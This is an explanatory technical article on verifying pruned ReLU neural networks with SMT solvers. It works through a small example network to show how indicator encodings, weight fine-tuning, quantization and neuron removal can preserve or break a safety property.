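# Encoding pruned neural networks for SMT solvers and verifying their safety properties

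## Neural networks, pruning and verification with constraint solvers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, including untested ones. Pruning removes connections or whole neurons from a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. An engineering team might verify a network that advises a small drone on how to avoid other aircraft, then prune it to fit on the drone's processor. The team would then need to determine whether the pruned network is still safe.

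A safety proof for the original network does not cover the pruned one, because pruning changes some of the weights, and one of the removed connections may have been keeping an output below its limit. In *MUC-G4*, which presents a method for verifying compressed networks, Li and Li (2025) warn that compression can introduce vulnerabilities, and that the usual empirical tests measure average performance without guaranteeing anything about all inputs. The pruned network therefore has to be checked as well. One way is to write the network and the safety requirement as a single logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula with arithmetic constraints has a solution.

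### Networks and pruning

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers: an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is in effect a short calculation. It multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by constants called weights, adds up the products, adds a further constant called the bias, and (in the hidden layers) applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they are just fixed numbers. The activation function that matters here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

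$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The ReLU function leaves a neuron's sum $z$ unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The neuron's phase on a given input is active when $z$ is zero or more and inactive when $z$ is negative.

An edge, or connection, is a weighted link from one neuron's output to a neuron in the next layer. The following network has six edges and is small enough to work through by hand. Its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between 0 and 1.

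$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$$
$$y = h_1 - h_2$$

Four edges run from the inputs to the hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Two more run from the hidden neurons to the output $y$, with weights 1 and −1. The only nonzero bias is 0.5, in $h_2$. On the input (1, 0), $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 1.5 and the output is −0.5.

Edge pruning, also called weight pruning or unstructured pruning, removes individual connections, which is the same as setting their weights to zero. Node pruning, a form of structured pruning, removes a whole neuron and every connection into and out of it. Percentages quoted for the two are not comparable. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five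 neurons and one output, which has 40 weights. Pruning 20% of the weights leaves 32. Pruning 20% of the hidden neurons, one from each layer, leaves 28, because removing a neuron also removes its connections.

Pruning methods use different criteria to choose which weights or neurons to remove. Magnitude pruning, the simplest, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they hardly affect the output. To prune whole neurons, it ranks them by the sum of the absolute values of their incoming weights. Sensitivity-based methods estimate how much each weight contributes to the training error, which requires derivatives and more computation. Neither criterion accounts for safety properties. After pruning, engineers often fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy. This matters for verification because the fine-tuned network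 differs from the original in its remaining weights as well as its missing connections.

### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a pair $(P, Q)$, where $P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ a condition on the output. A network $f$ has the property if every input that satisfies $P$ gives an output that satisfies $Q$.

The field's standard examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. These networks assign a score to each possible manoeuvre, and the system takes the one with the lowest score. One property, as Albarghouthi (2021) states it in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, is meant to prevent an overreaction to a slow, distant aircraft. $P$ requires the intruding aircraft to be slow and at least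 55,947 feet away while one's own aircraft is fast, and $Q$ requires the score for doing nothing to be below 1,500. Another much-studied property is local robustness, where $P$ confines the input to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input, such as a particular photograph, and $Q$ requires the predicted class to stay the same.

For the small network, let $P$ be the condition that both inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and let $Q$ be $y \le 1.6$.

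A property of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, so nobody can establish it by trying them one at a time. Its negation, however, concerns a single input. If the property fails, then some input satisfies $P$ while its output violates $Q$, and if no such input exists the property holds. Verifiers therefore search for a solution of

$$P(x) \land \neg Q(f(x))$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". For the small network this comes to looking for a point in the unit square at which $y > 1.6$.

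The search can end in three ways. SAT (satisfiable) means that the solver has found such an input, a counterexample, so the property is false. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, which proves the property. Unknown means that the solver stopped without an answer, usually because it ran out of time, and is not evidence for or against the property. Unknown results are not rare. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a trial in which a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local robustness questions about image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including about one in seven of the questions for one of the six classifiers.

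A verifier is sound if it answers UNSAT only when there is no counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a correct SAT or UNSAT answer. These terms describe the method, and a program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The counts ranged from one, for the overall winner, to 955, for an unfinished newcomer. A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the proposed counterexample. There is no comparable check for an UNSAT answer unless the solver also produces a proof that another program can check, and Ladner and colleagues list such proofs only as a long-term goal for the competition.

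The names SAT and UNSAT come from SAT solvers, an older kind of program that works on formulas made of true-or-false variables, such as "($p$ or $q$) and (not $p$ or $r$)". In satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), statements from a mathematical theory can replace these variables. For neural networks, the theory is usually linear real arithmetic, whose statements are inequalities such as $x_1 + 3x_2 \le 10$, where the variables are real numbers and can be multiplied only by constants.

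Inside an SMT solver, a SAT engine picks a combination of statements to treat as true, and a theory solver, typically a linear programming routine, checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all. If none do, the SAT engine records the conflict as a new clause, which rules out that combination, and tries another. The solver also uses these recorded conflicts to build unsat cores, which allow part of a proof to remain valid after pruning.

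Mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization technique, can express the same problems and is sometimes faster. Albarghouthi prefers SMT for its flexibility, because one formula can describe both the network and the ordinary code around it, such as a routine that parses the network's text input.

### Writing the network as a formula

The standard encoding, which Li and Li set out in full, gives each hidden neuron two variables: $z_{k,j}$ is the sum that neuron $j$ in layer $k$ computes, and $h_{k,j}$ is its output after the ReLU. The inputs count as layer 0, so $h_{0,j}$ is $x_j$. The weight on the edge from neuron $i$ of one layer to neuron $j$ of the next is $w_{k,i,j}$, and the bias is $b_{k,j}$.

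The formula begins with bounds on the inputs, which express $P$:

$$l_j \le x_j \le u_j$$

Then comes one linear equation for each neuron:

$$z_{k,j} = \sum_i w_{k,i,j}\, h_{k-1,i} + b_{k,j}$$

Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, where $\lor$ means "or":

$$(z_{k,j} \ge 0 \land h_{k,j} = z_{k,j}) \;\lor\; (z_{k,j} < 0 \land h_{k,j} = 0)$$

Output neurons have no ReLU, so they involve no such choice. The last constraint is the negation of $Q$, and the solver must satisfy all of these constraints together. The equations are linear only because the weights are constants. They also encode the removal of a connection, using a 0/1 indicator attached to its weight.

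For the small network, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the sums inside $h_1$ and $h_2$, the whole formula is short enough to print:

$$0 \le x_1 \le 1 \;\land\; 0 \le x_2 \le 1$$
$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 \;\land\; z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$$
$$(h_1 = z_1 \land z_1 \ge 0) \;\lor\; (h_1 = 0 \land z_1 < 0)$$
$$(h_2 = z_2 \land z_2 \ge 0) \;\lor\; (h_2 = 0 \land z_2 < 0)$$
$$y = h_1 - h_2 \;\land\; y > 1.6$$

Albarghouthi shows that an encoding of this kind captures the network exactly. Each run of the network corresponds to a solution of the constraints, and each solution to a run. An UNSAT answer therefore means that no counterexample exists, and a SAT answer gives the input values of a real one. The size of the formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons and edges. The exact correspondence holds for exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers.

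### Branching on phases

Everything in the formula is linear except the ReLU choices. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, each "or" reduces to one of its two sides, leaving a linear program, a set of linear constraints over real variables that can be solved in polynomial time. Most exact verification of ReLU networks relies on this observation and searches over phases. An early example is the verifier that Ehlers (2017) built from a SAT solver and a linear programming routine in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

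The solver searches a tree, starting at a root where no neuron's phase is fixed. It picks a neuron and creates two branches, one assuming that the neuron is active and the other that it is inactive, then repeats this with other neurons further down. If the constraints on a branch contradict one another, the solver abandons that branch and everything beneath it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as ending when a branch yields a counterexample or when the solver has closed every branch, in which case the answer is UNSAT.

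A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has $2^n$ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues found that a general-purpose SMT solver given the "or" statements directly tended to enumerate these combinations, and the approach worked only for very small networks.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An efficient method for it would therefore give an efficient method for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of true-or-false conditions with three terms each, and vice versa. Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it. This did not rule out that every counterexample involves numbers too long to write down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the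 phase of each ReLU, which takes one bit, and then solve the remaining linear program.

The other half of the proof encodes 3-SAT problems using ReLUs. The expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ acts as an "or", since it equals 1 if at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Further ReLUs restrict the inputs to 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange prove that the verification problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark of a hundred random 3-SAT formulas encoded as one-hidden-layer networks. The correct answers were known in advance, so the benchmark could expose bugs in the verifiers.

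NP-completeness does not mean that verification must take exponential time. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is an open question, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that many researchers used to make, turned out to be false in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables requires time exponential in $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential-time algorithm, and OpenAI announced its own refutation in the same week. Neither result has made verifiers faster. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

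Sälzer and Lange also give a result that is more useful in practice, that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit. Verification is slow when many ReLU phases are undecided, but a verifier can often settle many of them before it branches.

### Bounds, stable neurons and the triangle relaxation

The cheapest way to settle a phase is interval arithmetic. Start from the bounds on the inputs and compute, layer by layer, the smallest and largest value that each sum could take. If the output of neuron $i$ in the previous layer lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on its edge, then

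$$L = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b, \qquad U = \sum_i \max(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

are valid lower and upper bounds on the sum. In the small network $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2. For $z_2$, the term $x_1$ contributes something between 0 and 1, the term $-x_2$ something between −1 and 0, and the bias adds 0.5, so $z_2$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

Since $z_1$ is never negative, $h_1$ is active on every input in the region. A neuron whose phase is the same for every input under study is called stable. Because $h_1$ is stable, the equation $h_1 = z_1$ can replace its "or" in the formula. A neuron whose upper bound is below zero is also stable, and its output is always 0. The bounds of $z_2$ fall on both sides of zero, so interval arithmetic cannot determine the phase of $h_2$. That phase does change within the region, since $h_2$ is active at (1, 0) and inactive at (0, 1).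 Fixing the phase of $h_1$ therefore leaves two of the four combinations of phases.

Suppose first that $h_2$ is active, so that $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 \ge 0$. Then

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2 + 0.5) = 2x_2 - 0.5$$

and since $x_2$ is at most 1, $y$ is at most 1.5. Now suppose that $h_2$ is inactive. Then $y = x_1 + x_2$, but inactivity also means that $x_1 < x_2 - 0.5$, so $y$ is less than $2x_2 - 0.5$ and again cannot exceed 1.5. The network reaches that value at (1, 1), where $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$. The maximum of $y$ is therefore exactly 1.5. No input gives $y > 1.6$, both branches are UNSAT, and the property holds with 0.1 to spare.

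Interval arithmetic alone would not have proved this, because it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. It puts $h_1$ between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.5, and so allows $y$ to be as large as 2. That would require $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$ on the same input, but $h_1$ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where $h_2$ is 0.5.

A tighter approximation, which Ehlers introduced into verification, keeps that link. Suppose a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. In place of the "or", the verifier uses three linear inequalities:

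$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the $(z, h)$ plane, the inequalities enclose a triangle that has the bent line of the ReLU as two of its sides, hence the name triangle relaxation. For $h_2$ the third inequality becomes $h_2 \le 0.75\,(z_2 + 0.5)$. The relaxed formula contains no "or", so a single linear program decides it. Since the triangle contains every point the real ReLU can produce, the exact formula is UNSAT whenever the relaxed one is. If the relaxed formula is SAT, the exact one may still be UNSAT, because the solution could lie inside the triangle but off the ReLU line.

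In the small network, the relaxation is enough to prove $y \le 1.6$. The output $y$ is largest when $h_2$ is as small as the constraints permit, and the lower sides of the triangle are the ReLU itself, so the linear program returns the true maximum of 1.5 without branching. The relaxation is not enough to prove $y \ge -0.6$, although this property holds because the true minimum is −0.5. At the input (0, 0), the triangle allows $h_2$ to reach 0.75 when its real value is 0.5, so the relaxed formula has a solution with $y = -0.75$. This is not a counterexample, since the network outputs −0.5 there, but it prevents the proof. The verifier then has to branch on $h_2$. Fixing the phase of $h_2$ makes the linear programs exact, with a minimum of −0.5 on the active side and $y$ above 0.5 on the inactive side.

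Branching and bounding also help each other, because each phase the solver fixes narrows the bounds elsewhere. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) illustrate this in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* with another network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, in which a counterexample would need an output above zero. Before any branching, the bounds allow an output of up to 1. If the solver assumes that the second neuron is inactive, the upper bound on the output falls to −1, so the solver records that this neuron must be active. The lower bound of the first neuron then rises to 0.5, which fixes its phase too, and the remaining constraints have no solution. The solver has therefore ruled out all four combinations of phases after one guess. On a harder benchmark, recording conflicts in this way and periodically restarting the search let their solver verify 53% more problems.

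The fastest current tools use the same techniques, though most are not SMT solvers in the general sense. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers in 2026, as in 2025, combined branch-and-bound search with linear bounds propagated through the network on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances in the main track, 1,982 as UNSAT and 1,182 as SAT.

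## Writing removed connections into the formula

One way to encode a pruned network is to take the original network's formula and set the terms for the removed connections to zero. Li and Li give each edge an indicator, which is 1 if pruning removes the edge and 0 if it keeps it, and multiply the edge's weight by one minus the indicator. This changes only the equations for the neurons' sums, so the input bounds, the ReLU cases and the negated property stay the same.

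The formula in their paper lacks a closing parenthesis, and it uses the letter $i$ for the layer in the equation but for the source neuron in the definition of the indicator. Let $r_{k,i,j}$ be the indicator for the edge from neuron $i$ of layer $k-1$ to neuron $j$ of layer $k$. With the variable names introduced earlier, the corrected equation is

$$z_{k,j} = \sum_i (1 - r_{k,i,j})\, w_{k,i,j}\, h_{k-1,i} + b_{k,j}$$

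The term for an edge is unchanged if $r_{k,i,j}$ is 0 and becomes zero if $r_{k,i,j}$ is 1, whatever the source neuron's output. The bias has no indicator, so it remains even when a neuron loses all its incoming edges.

### Removing one edge from the small network

On the unit square, the output of the small network never exceeds 1.5, so the property $y \le 1.6$ holds. Now remove the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$. Its indicator is 1, the other five are 0, and the equation for $z_2$ becomes

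$$z_2 = (1-1)\cdot 1 \cdot x_1 + (1-0)\cdot(-1)\cdot x_2 + 0.5 = -x_2 + 0.5$$

At the input (1, 1), $z_2$ is −0.5, so $h_2$ is 0. The other hidden neuron still outputs 2. The output is therefore $2 - 0 = 2$, and the property fails, even though pruning only removed one connection.

A solver would find this counterexample on one of its two branches. If $h_2$ is active, then $x_2 \le 0.5$ and

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (0.5 - x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5 \le 1.5$$

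so that branch is still UNSAT. If $h_2$ is inactive, then $y = x_1 + x_2$, which exceeds 1.6 in a small triangle at the corner of the square. The triangle covers 8% of the input region, and ten test inputs drawn at random would all miss it about 43% of the time.

The property fails because the removed edge had been lowering the output. Its positive weight raised $h_2$, which the network subtracts from the output. Magnitude pruning would rank this edge equally with the others, because all six weights in the network have absolute value 1. Yet removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ instead gives $y = x_2 - h_2$, which is never more than 1, so the property still holds.

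### Why the formula stays linear

After pruning, every indicator and every weight is a known number, so the product $(1 - r_{k,i,j})\,w_{k,i,j}$ is a constant, equal to either the old weight or zero. The equation is still a sum of constants times variables.

SMT-LIB, the standard that defines the input language of SMT solvers, calls the logic of linear real arithmetic QF_LRA and requires every coefficient in it to be written out as a number. The program that writes the formula therefore works out $(1-r)w$ first, and the solver receives a line such as this one for the pruned neuron:

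```
(assert (= z2 (+ (* 0.0 x1) (* (- 1.0) x2) 0.5)))
```

The program could equally well omit the term with coefficient zero. But if the solver has to choose which connections to remove, each connection's term contains a product of two variables, the unknown indicator and the unknown neuron output.

The formula with indicators therefore has the same solutions as the formula for an ordinary network in which the removed weights are zero, so any verifier that can handle an ordinary network can handle a pruned one without special support for pruning. Pruning software relies on the same equivalence. Paganini's *Pruning Tutorial* explains that in PyTorch, a machine learning library, a pruned layer keeps its original weights alongside a mask of ones and zeros and combines the two to compute the pruned weights. A further command makes the pruning permanent by discarding the mask and storing the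 weights with their zeros.

The mask uses the opposite convention from the indicators. In PyTorch, and in the pruning algorithm that Lastruccio and colleagues use, 1 marks a connection that stays, so a mask entry $m$ corresponds to $r = 1 - m$. A program that copies the mask directly into the indicators will encode the wrong network. In the small example, it would keep only the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ and delete the other five, including both edges into the output. The output would then be 0 on every input, and the solver would prove $y \le 1.6$ for the encoded network even though the real pruned network violates it.

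Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so many edges share each weight. In the first layer of the network in Paganini's tutorial, with the usual 32 × 32 input image, each weight is used at 784 positions. A single zero in the mask therefore removes 784 edges, and the indicators for all of them must be 1.

### Matching the neurons of the two networks

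Even if zeroed weights give the same answer, the indicators are useful for relating the two networks. Li and Li build the pruned network's formula from the original's, so each remaining neuron keeps its variables, and the indicators mark exactly where the equations differ. A statement such as "$h_2$ is inactive" can then be carried from one formula to the other, as their method for reusing proofs requires.

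Other verification methods depend on a similar match. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records the tree of phase choices from the original network's proof and uses it to guide the search on an updated network. The tree's labels refer only to ReLU neurons, not to weights, so the tree applies to any network with the same architecture, including a pruned network stored with explicit zeros.

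*ReluDiff* (2020) pairs the neurons and edges of two networks in order to bound the difference between them. The small network shows why the pairing helps. Over the unit square, the original $z_2$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and the pruned one between −0.5 and 0.5. Someone who knew only these two ranges could conclude no more than that the original minus the pruned value lies between −1 and 2. Subtracting the equations first gives

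$$(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5) - (-x_2 + 0.5) = x_1$$

so the difference is between 0 and 1. More generally, if pruning leaves the other weights alone, the difference at any neuron $j$ in the first hidden layer is $\sum_i r_{1,i,j}\, w_{1,i,j}\, x_i$, a sum over the removed edges alone. In later layers the inputs to the neuron may differ as well, so a verifier has to carry the differences forward.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Revisiting Differential Verification* with a tool called VeryDiff, which bounds both networks and their difference layer by layer. They note that if one network has fewer neurons in a layer, adding rows of zeros to its weight matrix makes the layers match again. Without this padding, storing only the surviving neurons may change their numbering, in which case the verifier needs a record of their original numbers.

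A neuron in the pruned network can behave differently from the matching neuron in the original. For example, at the input (1, 1), $h_2$ is active in the original network and inactive in the pruned one. The match lets a verifier test whether an old conclusion about $h_2$ still holds, but it has to use the pruned network's equations to do so.

### When the remaining weights change

Li and Li assume that pruning leaves the remaining parameters unchanged. Some methods, such as Wanda, satisfy this assumption. Wanda prunes large language models by scoring each weight by its magnitude and by statistics of the activations it multiplies, then removing the low-scoring weights without changing the others. SparseGPT, which also prunes large language models, violates the assumption because it updates the remaining weights to reduce the error that pruning causes. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner,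 Roux et al., 2025) describes both methods.

Adjusting the remaining weights after pruning can improve a network's performance. Wagner and colleagues removed half the weights in the pruned layers of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. After pruning alone, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 9.14. It fell to 7.68 when they adapted the remaining weights one block at a time to reproduce the original model's internal activations. The pruning took three minutes and the adaptation took 1.4 hours. Language models are far larger than the networks that SMT solvers usually verify, and the benefit is less certain for smaller networks. Lastruccio and colleagues treat fine-tuning as optional and warn that it can make performance worse.

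Skipping the final fine-tuning does not guarantee unchanged weights, however. Lastruccio and colleagues prune in several rounds, and each round begins by retraining the network from its surviving weights. After two rounds, the weights already differ from those of the first trained network. If the safety proof is for that first network, the assumption of unchanged weights fails.

Ignoring the change can produce a false proof. Suppose that an engineer removes the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ in the small network. With the other weights unchanged, the output is at most 1, and the solver proves $y \le 1.6$. But $h_1$ used to compute $x_1 + x_2$ and now receives only $x_2$, so the engineer adjusts the surviving weight to bring the neuron's sum as close as possible to its old value. This is a one-neuron version of the matrix-by-matrix reconstruction that Wagner and colleagues describe. If the sample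 inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the weight $w'$ with the smallest average squared error is

$$w' = \frac{\mathrm{average}\big((x_1 + x_2)\,x_2\big)}{\mathrm{average}\big(x_2^2\big)} = \frac{1/4 + 1/3}{1/3} = 1.75$$

At the input (0, 1), $h_1$ is now 1.75 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is 1.75 and the property fails. The property still held after the removal alone, but the weight adjustment meant to compensate for the removal broke it. A formula with the right indicators and the old weights would not show this violation.

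The remedy is to write the new weights and biases into the formula together with the indicators:

$$z_{k,j} = \sum_i (1 - r_{k,i,j})\, w'_{k,i,j}\, h_{k-1,i} + b'_{k,j}$$

This is still linear because $w'$ and $b'$ are constants too. Wagner and colleagues write pruned and adapted weights in the same form, as $M \odot \hat{W}$, where $M$ is the mask, $\hat{W}$ holds the adapted weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry.

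The formula has to use the weights that the network will run with, so the network should be encoded after the last training step. The mask also has to apply during fine-tuning, or training may give removed connections nonzero weights again. PyTorch normally applies the mask each time the network runs, but once pruning is made permanent, the zeros are ordinary parameters that further training can change. Some fine-tuning methods train separate corrections and add them to the weights at the end, which can also replace the zeros. MaskLoRA, which Wagner and colleagues use for comparison, avoids this by keeping the corrections sparse.

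The repair makes the pruned network's formula correct but preserves less of the original formula. Removing one edge from the small network changes only one of its three equations, while fine-tuning may change all three. The neurons still match, but a conclusion from the original proof may depend on equations that no longer hold, even in parts of the network where pruning removed nothing.

### Comparison with quantized networks

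Quantization, the other common way to compress a network, stores numbers with fewer digits. Li and Li encode a quantized network by replacing the weights and biases with their rounded values:

$$z_{k,j} = \sum_i w'_{k,i,j}\, h_{k-1,i} + b'_{k,j}$$

This is the repaired pruning formula with every indicator set to 0. Conversely, a pruned and fine-tuned network fits the quantization formula if the removed weights are entered as zeros, so the indicators again don't affect the answer. They do separate two kinds of change that tend to differ in size. In Li and Li's illustration, quantization changes a weight of 1.24 by 0.04, to 1.2, while pruning the same edge would change it by 1.24.

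For pruning, the encoding is an exact account of the removal, because a weight of zero contributes nothing in any number format. For quantization, changing the numbers is often only part of what happens. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, define a quantized layer that also rounds each neuron's sum and cuts it off at a maximum value:

$$h = \max\big(0,\; \min(2^N - 1,\; \lfloor 2^{-s} z \rfloor)\big)$$

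Here $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down to a whole number, $s$ sets the scale, and $N$ is the number of bits available for the result. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses a similar definition, with integer weights and rounding to the nearest whole number after each hidden neuron's sum.

Rounding alone can make the unpruned small network violate the property. Its weights are all 1 or −1, which integers represent exactly. If the format for biases can represent 0.5, quantization changes none of the weights or biases, and Li and Li's encoding gives the original formula, for which $y \le 1.6$ is provable. If the hidden neurons can output only whole numbers, however, the result changes at (1, 1), where $z_2$ is 0.5. Debbas and colleagues round ties to the nearest even number, so $h_2$ becomes 0 and the output is 2. This violates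 the property at the same input and by the same amount as removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$.

Whole-number outputs are an extreme case, but Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found networks in practice whose properties held or failed depending on the numerical precision. They conclude that a proof about the network in real arithmetic gives no formal guarantee for the quantized version. Li and Li's quantization encoding is therefore exact only if rounding is limited to the weights and biases and the network still computes in real arithmetic.

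Encoding the rounding faithfully usually means replacing linear real arithmetic with a theory of bit-vectors, which represents numbers as fixed-length strings of bits. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that verification with a fixed number format is NP-complete, as it is in exact arithmetic, for both linear and bit-vector specifications. Henzinger and colleagues had earlier proved that verification with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Researchers believe that some of those problems are harder than any in NP, so the result seemed to show that quantization itself makes verification harder. But the proof uses numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, unlike the numbers in a network that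 runs on 8-bit hardware.

Quantized networks are still difficult to verify in practice because rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase with many steps, which makes the linear programming methods that work well on ReLU networks very inefficient. The formula for a network that is both pruned and quantized needs the indicators in its sums and the rounding in its activations. If the network is only pruned, the formula can stay within linear arithmetic, with the same two cases for each ReLU as before.

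## Removing a neuron as removing its connections

The indicator formula has to cover pruned neurons as well as pruned connections, and Li and Li use it for both. Their example is a network with one neuron and one further connection removed. They state without argument that pruning a neuron is a special case of pruning connections. This is true if the indicators remove the right connections, but the example doesn't show the need for this condition because all its biases are zero.

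### Cutting the outgoing edges

Let $d$ be a neuron in hidden layer $k$. To delete it, set $r_{k+1,d,j} = 1$ for every neuron $j$ in the next layer. The sums in that layer become

$$z_{k+1,j} = \sum_{i \ne d} (1 - r_{k+1,i,j})\, w_{k+1,i,j}\, h_{k,i} + b_{k+1,j}$$

which are the equations of a network that never contained $d$. No earlier layer uses the output of $d$, and neither does any other neuron in layer $k$. Layer $k+1$ therefore has the same values in both networks, so layer $k+2$ does too, and so on up to the output. The two networks agree on every input.

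The indicator formula still contains the equation and the ReLU cases for $d$ itself, but they cannot rule out a solution because they give $z_{k,d}$ and $h_{k,d}$ exactly one value each, whatever the previous layer outputs. Any solution for the smaller network therefore extends to a solution of the indicator formula, and removing the two extra variables from a solution of the indicator formula gives a solution for the smaller network. So the formulas are either both SAT or both UNSAT, which proves the special case.

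This proof does not use the incoming edges, so their indicators cannot change the answer, but they can change how much work the solver does. In the small network, cutting only the edge from $h_2$ to $y$ leaves $z_2$ ranging from −0.5 to 1.5, and a solver may waste time branching on the phase of a neuron that no longer affects the output. Cutting the incoming edges as well fixes $z_2$ at 0.5, which also fixes the phase.

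### Cutting only the incoming edges

If pruning removes all the edges into $d$ but keeps the edges out of it, the neuron's sum is just its bias, and its output is the constant $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_{k,d})$. If the bias is zero or negative, this constant is 0, which is equivalent to deleting the neuron. If the bias is positive, the output doesn't depend on the input but still adds a fixed amount to each sum in the next layer. The indicators in Li and Li's formula apply only to weights, so setting the indicators for the incoming weights to 1 cannot remove that amount. This case is realistic because pruning methods normally leave biases alone, as *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) points out.

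In the small network, whether the property holds depends on the constant. Cutting both edges into $h_2$ fixes it at 0.5, so $y = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, which is at most 1.5. Deleting $h_2$ instead gives $y = x_1 + x_2$, which reaches 2.

| Edges removed | Output of $h_2$ | Largest $y$ | $y \le 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$ | 1.5 | Holds |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x_2)$ | 2 | Fails |
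| Both edges into $h_2$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | Holds |
| All three edges of $h_2$ | No effect on $y$ | 2 | Fails |

The network in each row of the table has at least one fewer connection than the one in the row above, and whether the property holds changes from each row to the next. Removing more connections can therefore restore a property that earlier removals broke.

There are two ways to get rid of a constant neuron. One is to set its bias to zero, which completes the deletion. The other is to move the constant into the biases of the next layer, often called folding, which keeps the network's function unchanged. Lastruccio and colleagues give the update, which in the notation used here is

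$$b'_{k+1,j} = b_{k+1,j} + w_{k+1,d,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_{k,d})$$

for every neuron $j$ that $d$ still feeds. Once the biases include the constant, the outgoing edges can go. In the small network the output bias changes from 0 to $0 + (-1)(0.5) = -0.5$, and the remaining network computes $y = h_1 - 0.5$. If a layer has several constant neurons, each contributes a term of its own. Folding should start near the input, because a neuron that receives only constants becomes constant itself once they are in its bias.

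Some pruning software folds the constants, and some discards them. The Simplify library, described in Bragagnolo's *Exploring the Design and Implementation of Pruning Techniques for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), folds them. The method in *Leveraging Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) discards them along with the pruned weights, and the paper acknowledges that this does not preserve the network's function. In the small network, folding gives the third row of the table and discarding gives the fourth, so whoever writes the formula needs to know what the pruning program did with the biases.

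Papers define "dead" neurons differently, so the word is no guide here. Lastruccio and colleagues apply it to any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights, even if it outputs a positive constant. *AP* (2022), a paper on restoring activity in pruned networks, applies it to neurons whose output is zero.

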